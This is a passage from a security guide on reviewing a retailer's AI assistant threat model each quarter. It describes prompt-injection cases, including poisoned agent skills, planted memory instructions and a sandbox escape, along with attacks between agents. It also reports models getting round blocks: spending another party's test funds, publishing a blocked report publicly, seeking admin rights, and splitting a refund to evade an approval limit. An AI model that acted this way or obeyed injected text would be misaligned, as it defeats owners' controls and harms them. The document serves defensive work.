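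Software that reads tool descriptions is a weak substitute for a person. Yan built a proxy in which a model sorts tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting, and compared its labels with those of three people on 120 tools. In a simulated ban on each category, the proxy let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked. When the model repeatedly classified ten tools chosen for their difficulty, its action labels for five of them varied. Yan did not test intentionally misleading descriptions, and judges the classifier too unreliable to be a security boundary by itself.

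### Compromised packages and saved memory

OpenClaw is an agent that can act across a user's files, accounts and applications without constant supervision. Users extend it with "skills", packages they can download from a public registry. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, investigated four OpenClaw cases from January and February 2026 and added seven techniques to it as a result. Security researchers found or demonstrated all four cases, so the cases show what an attacker could do but are little evidence of how often such attacks happen.

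In one case, researchers hid a prompt in a skill's package, and when the skill ran, it could run any code on the user's computer. They also exploited weaknesses in an interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour. A registry's download count is therefore poor evidence that a package is safe. Criminals were also distributing malicious skills at about that time. Pogorelec reports that in February the malware-scanning service VirusTotal found skills that posed as automation packages but contained password-stealing and remote-control software.

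Unlike a remote MCP tool, a package runs on the retailer's own machines. If it runs in the same process as the assistant, it may be able to read every credential there, including the one for refunds, and use them without involving the model. Defences against prompt injection would not prevent this. The retailer should pin each package to a version that someone has examined, and run it as a separate program that holds only the credential it needs.

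In another of MITRE's cases, the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated a lasting attack on OpenClaw. Hidden instructions on a web page led the agent to run a script, which planted further instructions in the agent's future system prompts. These let the attacker send the agent new commands from a remote server. MITRE also found that OpenClaw saved web page text, users' commands and skill output in the same way, with no trust level or expiry date.

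Memory poisoning in the retailer's assistant would probably be less dramatic. Suppose the assistant keeps notes on customers. A man claims in an email that the shop has exempted him from returning goods before a refund, and the model saves this as a note. No refund tool is available in an email conversation, so nothing else happens. A month later he signs in to chat, and the note appears in the context as one of the retailer's own records, with no sign that it came from him. The retailer can record the origin and date of every note and delete old ones. It should also let only its own code write notes that affect money, such as exemptions.

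### Several agents working together

In some applications, an orchestrator divides a task among specialist agents and combines their results. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, built a system like this to analyse financial documents, with five specialists for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output.

Paul and Nandy identified 14 attack vectors, or ways for hostile text to influence an agent, and prepared 50 attack texts for each. Two security researchers wrote the first texts by hand. The team then used templates to generate more and revised the ones that failed against the agents' system prompts. An attack counted as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope. Paul and Nandy tested every vector on three models from 2024 and reported the highest of the three success rates.

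| Where the attack enters | Vectors | System-prompt instructions only | With all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool results and descriptions | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |
| Overall, as reported | 14 | 31.2% | 4.2% |

The overall figure after defences doesn't match the rows above it, which average 3.2% when weighted by the number of vectors. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

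A cryptographic signature on each message, with a record of which agents had contributed to it, by itself cut the success rate of attacks in messages from 31% to 2.8%. A filter at every agent's boundary checked the format and length of messages and checked for instructions, which reduced the success rate of attacks through tools from 43% to 9.5%. Restrictions in the infrastructure, outside the prompts, stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. A monitor checked for unusual patterns of messages, and the success rate of attacks on the orchestrator's coordination fell from 28% to 4.5%. Together, the four defences added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second task.

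The result for signatures is surprisingly good, because a signature proves only which agent sent a message. An agent that has already followed a hostile document will still sign its next message correctly. The record of contributors might help the receiving agent discount such a message, though the paper attributes the improvement to attackers' inability to forge signatures. Anyone who copies this defence should test it with a manipulated agent that has a valid key.

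The results come from one test system with six agents, one kind of work and old models. The attack texts were fixed before they were tested against the defences, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better. The reported starting rate is also the highest of three, so it looks worse than a typical model's. The percentages wouldn't transfer to the retailer, but the ranking of attack routes might, since tool results were the easiest way in.

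If the retailer split its assistant into a chat agent and a refund agent, the messages between them would need their own arrow on the diagram. The refund agent might receive only an order number, an amount and the word "approved", and so be unable to tell whether the customer had asked for a refund. *From Monoliths to Swarms* lists this loss of context as a weakness of multi-agent systems, because an agent that has only a fragment of the conversation can't easily check it against the user's request.

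### Harm without an outside attacker

In 2026 several developers reported that their models had taken unauthorised actions in pursuit of assigned tasks, with no outsider directing them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes actions during security evaluations that were misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Anthropic found recklessness in incidents during its own evaluations, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, because the models in the evaluations were instructed to carry out attacks and ran without the usual safeguards.

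Milder versions have occurred in ordinary work. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026) reports that a model updating a trading application needed to pay a fee on a test network and used someone else's test funds, having reasoned that they were worthless. OpenAI said the model had relied on its own estimate of the harm instead of getting the account owner's permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two agents that were stopped by an automated check. One failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. The other was asked to set up read-only access to billing and tried to get full administrative control.

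The retailer's assistant could do something similar. Suppose a customer returns a £120 blender. Refunds over £100 need a staff member's approval, so the code rejects the request, and the model issues two refunds of £60 instead. The customer may well be owed the money, but no member of staff has approved the refund. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another way when refused. It also warns that an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond its task.

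The threat model needs a separate entry for misuse that involves no untrusted source, because every path in the retailer's table begins with one. The team can add a row called "no outsider" and fill in the same three tools. Some of the controls for attacks still apply, such as a ceiling on the order's total, but a filter for hostile text doesn't, because there is none to find. The likelihood also differs, because an attack requires someone with a motive, while this misuse requires only a difficult request, and the retailer gets those every day. When the code refuses a call, it should pass the conversation to a person and record any similar call that follows.

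### Credentials, limits and isolation

Narrow credentials are the best place to start, because they limit what a tool can do, whatever the model writes. Each tool should have its own credential, with the fewest rights that let it work, and should act with the rights of the customer it is serving. OWASP advises that the system receiving the requests should check each one and decide whether to allow it. A tool can still be misused within its rights. The assistant has to be able to pay refunds, and no credential can stop it from paying an undeserved one.

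Limits in the code reduce the cost of that misuse. The retailer would lose £200,000 a day if all 2,000 of its daily conversations ended in a £100 refund. On an ordinary day it might pay 100 refunds averaging £35, or £3,500. A daily cap of £5,000 would leave room for a busy day and reduce the worst-case loss by 97.5%. An attacker could use up the cap on purpose to block everyone else's refunds, so requests that exceed the cap should go to staff instead of failing.

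Isolation means running tools where they can't reach anything else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* likewise finds that a sandbox limits the damage only when correctly configured. The settings also need protection. In another of MITRE's OpenClaw cases, a single click on a malicious link let an attacker change the agent's configuration, turn off the user's confirmations and break out of the isolated environment. The retailer should keep its ceilings and approval rules where neither the model nor any of its tools can write.

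### How well people review what they approve

Human approval looks like the natural answer to everything that the other controls miss. The evidence for it is discouraging.

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so this rate alone proves little. The company also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, in which the organisers replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which uses a model to review each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

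Anthropic was arguing for turning that automated check on by default. The testers also worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, and people guarding their own files may be more careful. Even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

In Yan's study, 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 requests to overstep, or 40%. Some of these requests were harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. Excluding the phone call, they still approved 32%, including requests to read private messages and permanently delete an old timesheet.

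Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Writing rules didn't make them stricter, mainly because choosing "ask" put off most of the decisions.

Care in reviewing code doesn't seem to carry over to approving an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

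Approval prompts are part of the reason user review fails to prevent harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the effect. For example, a short command that runs a script doesn't show what is in the script.

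*Approve What, Exactly?* proposes that software should work out an action's real effect from the pending call and show it to the approver, and that the approval should cover only that effect. In its experiments, approvers were more lenient when they saw the agent's own justification, and showing them the real effect largely removed this bias. The approvers were language models, so the result may not hold for people, but the design is sensible anyway. The retailer's approval screen could show the refund amount, the price of the item, earlier refunds to the same customer and her original message, all taken from the retailer's own records. The model's explanation could come last or be left out.

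The number of requests staff must review matters as much as the design of the approval step. If staff saw only refunds above £50 and second refunds on the same order, they might have 20 decisions a day instead of 200, and could give each a few minutes. An automated check could review the rest, although Anthropic's missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and a check that relies on a model may also be open to manipulation. The team should treat human approval in the threat model as a control that will sometimes fail, and make sure that a wrongly approved refund is still subject to the daily cap.

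### Changes that add or enlarge a capability

| Change | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Someone adds a tool or connects an MCP server | New combinations with the existing tools |
| A tool gains an argument, such as a different card for the refund | Money can go to a stranger instead of back to the customer |
| The account behind a tool receives wider rights | A fault in the tool can reach more data |
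| A manager raises a ceiling, or a developer applies it to each call instead of the whole order | Larger losses from the same attack |
| Staff stop approving some actions, or choose "don't ask again" | Mistakes take effect before anyone sees them |
| A supplier updates a package or a tool description | A familiar name covers different behaviour |
| The team divides the assistant into several agents | Messages between agents become a way in |

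Multi-agent systems can also change while they run. *SoK* (2026), a review of their security, recommends that threat models track changes in membership, communication, stored information and the authority available to each agent. If agents can recruit other agents, a diagram drawn at launch may be out of date the same day.

A new model version belongs on the retailer's list even if every tool and limit stays the same. When the code blocked the £120 refund for the blender, the old model may have apologised, but the new one may try two refunds of £60 instead.

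## Finding out what has changed since the last review

A retailer knows when it has deliberately switched to a new model, but much else can change between two reviews without anyone telling the security team. Inside the business, staff change the assistant and what it can access. Outside, researchers and criminals find new attack techniques, other companies have incidents, and defences that once looked sound turn out to fail. Both kinds of change leave records, but these are scattered and incomplete.

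### Changes inside the business

| Change | Where to look | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The application's settings, and the model name that comes back with each reply | A general name that now points to a newer model |
| Prompts | The code repository | Wording that staff edit in a web console |
| Tools | The code, the list of connected MCP servers and the stored fingerprints | New behaviour behind an unchanged description |
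| Permissions | Access lists for the database and payment accounts, and the settings that hold the ceilings | Temporary rights that nobody withdrew |
| Data sources | The jobs that fill the document store | A new kind of document in an old folder |
| Suppliers | Contracts, invoices and the list of installed packages | The suppliers' own suppliers |
| User groups | The sign-in system and the launch plans | People who share an account |

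The easiest way to use these records is to compare snapshots. At the end of each review, the team exports the settings, prompts, tool list, access rights and package versions into a dated folder. At the next review, it exports them again and uses ordinary file-comparison software to find every line that differs. A more formal version is the AI bill of materials, which lists a system's components and where they came from. The OWASP GenAI Security Project includes it among its patterns for data security.

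Logs are a useful check on the snapshots. If last quarter's logs contain a tool name or a model version that the threat model doesn't mention, somebody changed something without recording it. This works only if the application logs tool names and model versions. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends recording the model version along with the output, mainly to make troubleshooting easier.

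A change in who uses the assistant is the easiest to overlook, since it may not change any files. Suppose the retailer opens its shop to French customers. The code, model and tools stay the same, but the team has only tested attacks in English. Or suppose it admits trade customers, who order by the pallet. Nearly all their refunds exceed £100 and go to staff for approval, so someone will probably ask to raise that limit within a month.

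### What a model's supplier can change by itself

The retailer's model is hosted (it runs on the supplier's computers), so part of the system changes on the supplier's schedule. Suppliers commonly offer a model under both a fixed name, with a date or version number, and a general name for whichever version they currently recommend. If the application uses the general name, its model can change without the retailer doing anything. If it uses the fixed name, the retailer chooses when to switch, at least until the supplier retires the old version.

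Even when the customer fixes the model version, the supplier may still change the filters that screen requests and replies, the text it wraps around tool descriptions, the tools it runs on its own servers and, if the contract allows, how long it keeps conversations. Some of these changes are improvements, as when OpenAI changed its own systems to close the leak through address lookups. A customer who had recorded in the threat model that the code container could not send data out would have been wrong until that repair, and might not have noticed the error or the fix.

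Suppliers announce many changes in release notes or by email. The emails tend to go to the person who opened the account, who may work in finance or have left, so it is better to register a shared address. The retailer can also ask for a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of changes to data retention and subcontractors.

If a supplier changes a model without announcing it, the model's behaviour may be the only evidence. Every week, the team can run the same small set of ordinary requests, whose correct tool calls it knows, against a copy of the assistant that can't move real money. A single odd reply means little because the model's replies vary by chance. But suppose the assistant gave the customer with the £120 blender two £60 refunds in none of 50 runs last month and in six of 50 this month. Chance alone would rarely produce that difference, so someone should find out what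 changed.

### Where new techniques and incidents appear

ATLAS, the MITRE catalogue that gained seven entries from the OpenClaw cases, is the most systematic source for new techniques. It lists attackers' aims, the techniques used for each, countermeasures and case studies. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that it has moved to monthly releases. A phase of work with 16 companies, which ended with the April 2026 update, helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, but only just over ten countermeasures.

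A quarterly reviewer therefore has about three releases to go through, and can skip whatever hasn't changed. ATLAS also has a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. Older entries are worth checking for moves between the two, because a technique becomes a bigger concern once attackers start using it outside the laboratory, even if its description stays the same. MITRE has also begun to produce a faster analysis of major incidents, the Rapid Response Report. But ATLAS describes methods of attack, so the retailer can't use it to find out which of its packages needs an update.

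The OWASP GenAI Security Project's quarterly round-ups describe incidents. OWASP says the round-up for the first quarter of 2026 isn't meant to be exhaustive and the one for the second quarter consists of six selected cases. It has gathered such cases from online sources and direct reports, and they include both real attacks and weaknesses that researchers demonstrated. Reviewers therefore can't use the number of cases to tell whether attacks are rising or falling. The periods also overlap, since the first-quarter round-up ran to 11 April and the next one started from 1 April.

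The best-known lists of software flaws use CVE numbers, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which give each publicly disclosed flaw a unique label. A team might hope to follow the whole external stream by watching for new CVE numbers. The first-quarter round-up is a reason not to. Claw Times, a news site about AI agents, lists its eight incidents:

| Incident | What happened | CVE number in the list |
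|---|---|---|
| Mexican government breach | Attackers used Claude and other AI tools to help them break into government agencies | – |
| OpenClaw inbox deletion | An agent deleted the contents of a user's inbox | – |
| Meta data leak | An internal agent exposed data through a fault in its privileges or settings | – |
| Vertex AI "Double Agent" | An agent on Google's cloud platform could abuse its privileges | – |
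| Claude Code leak | A campaign combined leaked source code with malicious software | – |
| Mercor and LiteLLM | A compromised software package affected AI laboratories through a supplier | – |
| Flowise | Attackers ran their own code through a flaw in the product's MCP settings | CVE-2025-59528 |
| GrafanaGhost | Injected text opened a way to take data out through Grafana's AI features | – |

Only one of the eight appears under a CVE number, though others may also involve numbered flaws. The third-quarter round-up gives CVE references "where available", which suggests that gaps remain. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*, an account of the first-quarter round-up, attributes many of the risks to misconfiguration, excessive permissions and poor design, which explains the gaps. If the retailer's order-lookup tool uses a database account that can delete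 orders, for example, nobody will issue a CVE number for that mistake.

The Flowise flaw has a number from 2025, but the round-up includes it because attackers were exploiting it in 2026. A reviewer who looked only at numbers issued since the last review would have missed it. CISA's public list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit helps reviewers catch such cases.

CVE counts have misled people before. Jericho (2015), in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, objected to a news report that SQL injection flaws had surged to a three-year high. The report used CVE data, which was never guaranteed to cover every public disclosure. Such a count can rise because people record more flaws, even if the number that exist stays the same.

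There are also too many new CVE entries for most teams to read. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly disclosures doubled in 2026 and that half of the flaws found by AI let an attacker run code remotely. The retailer should use software to match new entries against its list of installed packages, and read only the matches. For incidents without CVE numbers, it can search *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index of more than 7,000 entries linked to the OWASP and ATLAS categories.

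News that a defence has stopped working usually comes from research papers and from people who describe how they got past a product. None of the sources above is designed to report it. The simplest way to find it is to search each quarter for the name of every defence that the threat model relies on. A retailer that had listed PromptGuard as a control would then have found the adaptive attacks that beat it.

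Attackers' tools are also changing. The OWASP project's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* compares attacks on live targets by people using AI with those by autonomous AI agents. Both kinds of attack required less expertise than before, but still some. The autonomous agents often produced noisy, repetitive activity, so their unusual bursts of requests may be easier to spot than the activity of a patient person using an AI assistant.

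### A list of risks and its incident count

OWASP's Top 10 lists change much less often. The list for LLM applications has had editions for 2023, 2025 and 2026. The latest, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026), came out on 3 August. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) published a separate list for agents in December 2025, compiled with more than 100 contributors. The LLM list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agentic list treats it as something that acts. The retailer needs both because its assistant answers questions and pays refunds.

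A new edition can make old records misleading. Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for LLM applications, notes that LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption (uncontrolled and costly use of the model) in 2026. If the retailer's threat model says only "LLM06", next year's reviewer will look up the wrong risk. Categories can also widen, as when system prompt leakage became hidden context exposure, which includes tool descriptions and retrieved policy text.

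The 2026 edition also draws on conflicting evidence. Earlier editions ranked risks by a vote among practitioners, but this time the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) also tested the practitioners' judgement against real incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one-quarter.

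Voters put prompt injection first, but OWASP acknowledges that the incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. The vote prevailed because it carries 75% of the weight. If the vote and the incidents each gave a risk a score out of ten, and the final score were a simple weighted average, a risk with ten from the voters and zero from the incidents would score 7.5. A risk with a perfect incident score would need about 6.7 from the voters to beat it. Prompt injection's first place therefore reflects what practitioners believe, and the incident data adds no support for it.

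OWASP explains the low count by saying, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti goes further and treats the low count as a sign that the defences are working. They may be working for some applications, but a low count can't establish that. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked failed against determined opponents, so similar defences probably wouldn't keep the count down if many skilled attackers were trying. Limits in code might, but nobody has counted how many applications have them. Teams presumably also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet leaks rank high in both the vote and the incident data.

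Under-reporting would produce the same low count. A successful injection leaves a series of tool calls that look normal. If a hostile email obtained a £35 refund, the retailer would probably record it as an ordinary refund and never learn of the attack. Owners who do notice an attack may have no duty to tell anyone. A new European reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026, but Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, describes it as aimed at something else.

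The way people sort incidents can also affect the counts. Prompt injection is a cause, while several other entries on the list describe results. Respan notes that excessive agency covers damaging actions whatever made the model misbehave, so a refund triggered by prompt injection would fit both categories. EchoLeak would fit under both prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. OWASP matched the Mexican breach to three categories across its two lists in the first-quarter round-up. If whoever classified the 6,639 incidents gave each one a single label and usually chose the result, prompt injection would hardly appear in the count.

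The 1,075 incidents with too little detail to classify could also change the ranking if a few hundred of them were injections. The ten categories average only about 664 classified incidents each.

It is also possible that few criminals use prompt injection yet, in which case the count is roughly right and the vote is better understood as a forecast. Khodayari and colleagues found hardly any attempts to steal secrets among the injections they collected from the web.

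Strong defences, under-reporting and misclassification would all make the count lower than the danger warrants, and we can't tell from the public figures how much each contributes. Someone could test for misclassification fairly easily by taking a random sample of, say, 300 incidents from the other categories and checking how many began with hostile text. Testing the effect of defences would require records of blocked attempts, which companies seldom publish. Until those tests are done, misclassification seems at least as likely an explanation as strong defences, because the categories overlap by design.

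Misinformation has the opposite pattern, as voters ranked it near the bottom but it ranks near the top in the incident data. Part of the reason may be that, by Respan's account, OWASP drew on an AI-harm database as well as vulnerability databases. Anyone can notice and report a wrong answer, but it may take an expert to recognise an injection. Even so, the retailer should take this disagreement seriously. Its assistant is probably more likely to invent a 90-day returns period this quarter than to pay a refund to an attacker, although the invention may cost less.

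For a particular application, a category's rank matters less than whether the reported attacks could happen there. For example, prompt injection can't move money in an application that can't make payments, however highly voters rank it.

### Turning a report into a decision

A reviewer can sort most reports by checking whether the application has the source the attack comes through, has the capability it ultimately uses, and lacks a control to stop it.

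If the application has the source and the capability a reported attack needs, and no control blocks the attack, the team acts at once instead of waiting for the review. If a control is meant to block it, the team keeps the report and tests that control against the new attack. If the application lacks the source or the capability, the reviewer closes the report and notes what change would reopen it. The team treats any condition it is unsure about as met until someone has checked.

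Claw Times, for example, lists MCPwn among the disclosures that followed the first-quarter round-up in April 2026. MCPwn is a flaw in the MCP feature of nginx-ui, a program for managing web servers. It has a CVE number and a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The reviewer searches the list of installed software, finds no nginx-ui, and closes the report in five minutes, with a note to reopen it if the web team installs the program. If the program had been there, the reviewer would next have checked whether outsiders could reach it and whether the installed version was still vulnerable.

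The Vertex AI case from the first-quarter round-up takes longer to review, although it has no CVE number in the list and the retailer doesn't use Vertex AI. Researchers found that an agent with too many default permissions could read sensitive data, extract credentials and move on to other parts of the cloud account. The retailer's code also runs in a cloud account. Strangers can write to the assistant, so the source is present. The reviewer doesn't know whether anyone ever reduced the account's default permissions, so the capability and the gap both count as present, and someone has to check the permissions that day. If the account can access every storage folder the retailer owns, the case will have led the reviewer to a weakness that a search for "Vertex AI" in the list of suppliers would have missed.

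SearchLeak, the attack that began with a link to Microsoft's own website, falls between the two. It needed a page that passed instructions from the link to the model. The retailer's chat window opens empty, so the reviewer can close the report. But marketing teams like links that open a chat with a question already typed in, and the first such link would supply the missing source. The reviewer should record this in the note on the closed report, and someone should tell the marketing team about the risk.

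The rule is least reliable for controls, because people tend to overestimate how much a control does. Microsoft had a control at almost every step of the EchoLeak attack, and the attack got past each one. A detector or an instruction in the prompt should therefore not be enough to close a report. A limit in code can be enough if someone has confirmed that it blocks the reported attack route.

The rule also needs adjusting for incidents without an attacker. The OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's inbox may not have read any hostile text, so a reviewer who required an untrusted source would close the report too early. For these cases, the reviewer uses the "no outsider" row of the table of paths and checks only the capability and the control. The retailer's assistant can't delete email today unless the ready-made email package is still installed.

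## The quarterly review, step by step

When the review begins, the retailer's team already has a dated snapshot of the assistant and a set of outside reports that someone has sorted. The review turns these into decisions and writes them in the threat register, a list that gives each threat's control, owner and current status. It has eight steps:

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze an inventory | Deployed settings, prompts, tools, access rights and data sources | A dated list that nobody edits during the review |
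| 2. Compare it with the last one | Both inventories and the sorted outside reports | A list of differences, with the person behind each change |
| 3. Redraw the changed flows | The differences and the last diagram | A diagram of the system as it now runs |
| 4. List new and removed paths | The new diagram | A grid of sources and capabilities |
| 5. Re-examine the assumptions behind old entries | The register and the differences | Old entries marked sound, doubtful or obsolete |
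| 6. Assign tests | New and doubtful entries | A test, a tester and a deadline for each |
| 7. Decide treatment | Test results and the cost of each control | A decision to reduce, remove, transfer or accept each risk |
| 8. Record residual risk and sign off | The decisions | A signed register with expiry dates |

Developers can keep deploying changes to the assistant after the list is frozen. The next review covers these changes, unless one is too serious to wait. One person can do steps 1 to 3 in advance. Steps 4 to 6 fit into one meeting, and steps 7 and 8 fit into another a week or two later, when the test results are in.

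*Continuous TRAIL* (2025), a guide to maintaining a threat model from the security consultancy Trail of Bits, recommends keeping only a few parts current while a system is still developing: its trust zones (groups of components where access to one brings access to the rest), the connections between zones, the possible attackers and the security assumptions. A team that tried to update every table and diagram each quarter would soon give up. Detailed lists of components can wait until the system is stable. The retailer's assistant may never be stable, but its team can still save effort this way, because renaming a function inside one zone rarely changes who can attack what. The list of tools must be complete, though, since every tool is a capability.

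### Who takes part and what they keep

For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 security practitioners at seven large organisations. The practitioners' threat modelling sessions usually brought together the developers, an architect and the product owner (who decides what the team builds), with a facilitator from the security team. Two practitioners thought incident responders would be particularly useful because they know what attackers actually do, but responders rarely had time to come.

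At the review, the retailer needs the engineers who look after the tools, the product owner, a facilitator and the head of customer support, whose staff approve refunds and are the first to hear complaints. It also needs a budget holder to sign for any risk it accepts, because accepting a risk means accepting the loss it may cause. If a manager has just raised the refund limit, someone else, perhaps from finance, should sign for that risk.

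The team keeps both inventories, the list of differences, the old and new diagrams, the test records and the signed register. Each test record gives the date, the model version, the settings and the number of attempts and successes, so that someone else can repeat the test. Trail of Bits also advises writing down why the team chose one fix over the others, or why it accepted a risk, which helps avoid repeating the argument when a new engineer proposes a rejected option. The code repository is a convenient place for the register because it records who made each edit and when. Attack texts that worked should be stored somewhere with tighter access.

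### One quarter for the retailer's assistant

This quarter's comparison turns up five differences:

- The developers connected a parcel carrier's MCP server, which can report where a parcel is and redirect it to another address.
- They gave the assistant saved memory, so it can write notes about a customer and read them in later conversations.
- A manager raised the limit on refunds without staff approval from £100 to £500.
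- The retailer moved to a new version of the model.
- The chat window stopped showing images.

Step 3 adds the carrier to the diagram as an external entity and the saved notes as a data store. For each new connection, Trail of Bits suggests asking whether it breaks an assumption or crosses a trust boundary, what controls it has, and who could now reach something they couldn't before. With the carrier, that could be anyone expecting a parcel, because recipients can often type instructions for the driver. If the tracking results repeat those instructions, a fraudster can send text to the retailer's model through the carrier.

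In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) urge suppliers to publish their threat models, partly so that customers can see which inputs the supplier checks and which customers must check themselves. The retailer can ask the carrier for its threat model. If the carrier has nothing to send, the team should assume that nobody checks the drivers' instructions.

#### From 9 paths to 25

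Last quarter the assistant had three untrusted sources and three capabilities, which made 3 × 3 = 9 possible paths from a source to a capability. The carrier's server adds a source (its results) and a capability (redirecting a parcel), which brings the total to 4 × 4 = 16. Saved memory adds another source (the saved notes) and another capability (saving a note), which brings the total to 5 × 5 = 25. The grid below shows which change added each path.

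| Source | Read an order | Issue a refund | Send an email | Redirect a parcel | Save a note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web chat | Old | Old | Old | Carrier | Memory |
| Incoming email | Old | Old | Old | Carrier | Memory |
| Product reviews | Old | Old | Old | Carrier | Memory |
| Carrier's results | Carrier | Carrier | Carrier | Carrier | Memory |
| Saved notes | Memory | Memory | Memory | Memory | Memory |

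Connecting the carrier added 7 paths, and memory added 9, although each looked like a single feature when the developers proposed it. If an application has *n* sources and *n* capabilities, adding one of each creates 2*n* + 1 new paths. The same kind of feature therefore takes longer to review as the application grows.

Raising the refund limit from £100 to £500 doesn't change the grid, but it lets an attacker take more money with each refund through any open path in the refund column. The retailer caps total refunds at £5,000 a day. An attacker previously needed 50 successful refunds to reach that cap and now needs only ten, which staff are less likely to notice.

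#### Old entries that no longer hold

In step 5, the team reads each old entry alongside the list of differences and checks whether its assumptions still hold. Last quarter's entry for email and refunds listed the path as removed, and the code still withholds the refund tool from email conversations. The entry is now wrong, even though that control hasn't changed, because a false claim in an email can become a note that the model reads in a later chat where refunds are available. The fraudster's text now takes two steps instead of one, and each step falls in a grid cell that looks unremarkable on its own.

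If a hostile user review leads the model to save a note on a customer's record, deleting the review won't delete the note.

The new model version makes last quarter's test results unreliable on every path, because they describe how the old model behaved. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating model updates as security-relevant events, especially where the application has tools or private data. Some old results remain partly valid. If the code that rejects other people's order numbers hasn't changed, it should reject them whichever model submits them. The team should still repeat that test, since it takes only minutes and the code may have changed without anyone recording it.

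#### Tests and treatment

If the team tests the new model, the carrier's tools and saved memory all at once, a failure will be hard to explain. *AI Assurance* (2026) calls changing a model and its prompt at the same time the riskiest kind of update, and recommends isolating each change before testing them together. The retailer can separate its changes by first running the new model with last quarter's tools, then adding the carrier's tools, and then memory. *RADE* (2026) advises reusing one set of test requests to show what changed between versions, and adding a fresh set alongside it.

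For treatment, the team looks for controls that cover several paths. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, trace attacks on their healthcare assistant from the first foothold to the final harm, and find that different kinds of attack often pass through the same few points. They then compare whole sets of controls by cost and by how much harder each set makes the attacks. The retailer has three such points:

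- Its code can reduce the carrier's tracking results to a date and a status from a fixed list, such as "out for delivery" or "lost". The driver's instructions never reach the model, so one control narrows the whole carrier row.
- Notes can have fixed fields, such as a preferred contact method, with no free text and nothing that affects refunds. This makes memory less useful, but covers both its row and its column.
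- The refund tool can pay more than £100 only when the warehouse has logged the returned item. This covers the refund column. A fraudster could still return a box of bricks, so the warehouse has to open it.

No such check works for redirecting parcels, because the tool exists to send goods somewhere other than the address on the order. The code could allow only addresses already on the customer's account, but many people redirect a parcel because they'll be somewhere new. If the carrier has a page where recipients can prove who they are and redirect a parcel, the retailer can remove the tool and have the assistant link to that page instead. The retailer loses a minor convenience, and the number of paths falls by five to 20. The retailer should ask the carrier for a credential that can only track parcels, because with only an instruction in the prompt, the assistant would still be able to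 redirect them.

The revised register then contains entries like these:

| Path | What changed | Control | Test needed | Owner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web chat to refund | Limit now £500; new model | Above £100, only after the warehouse logs the return | Ask for £400 without returning anything | Refunds engineer | Reduce |
| Incoming email to refund | Notes can carry email text into chat | No note-saving in email conversations | Make a false claim by email, then sign in to chat | Memory engineer | Reduce |
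| Product reviews to refund | Limit now £500; new model | Warehouse check; code sets the amount | Post hostile reviews on a trial copy | Refunds engineer | Accept what remains until 31 March |
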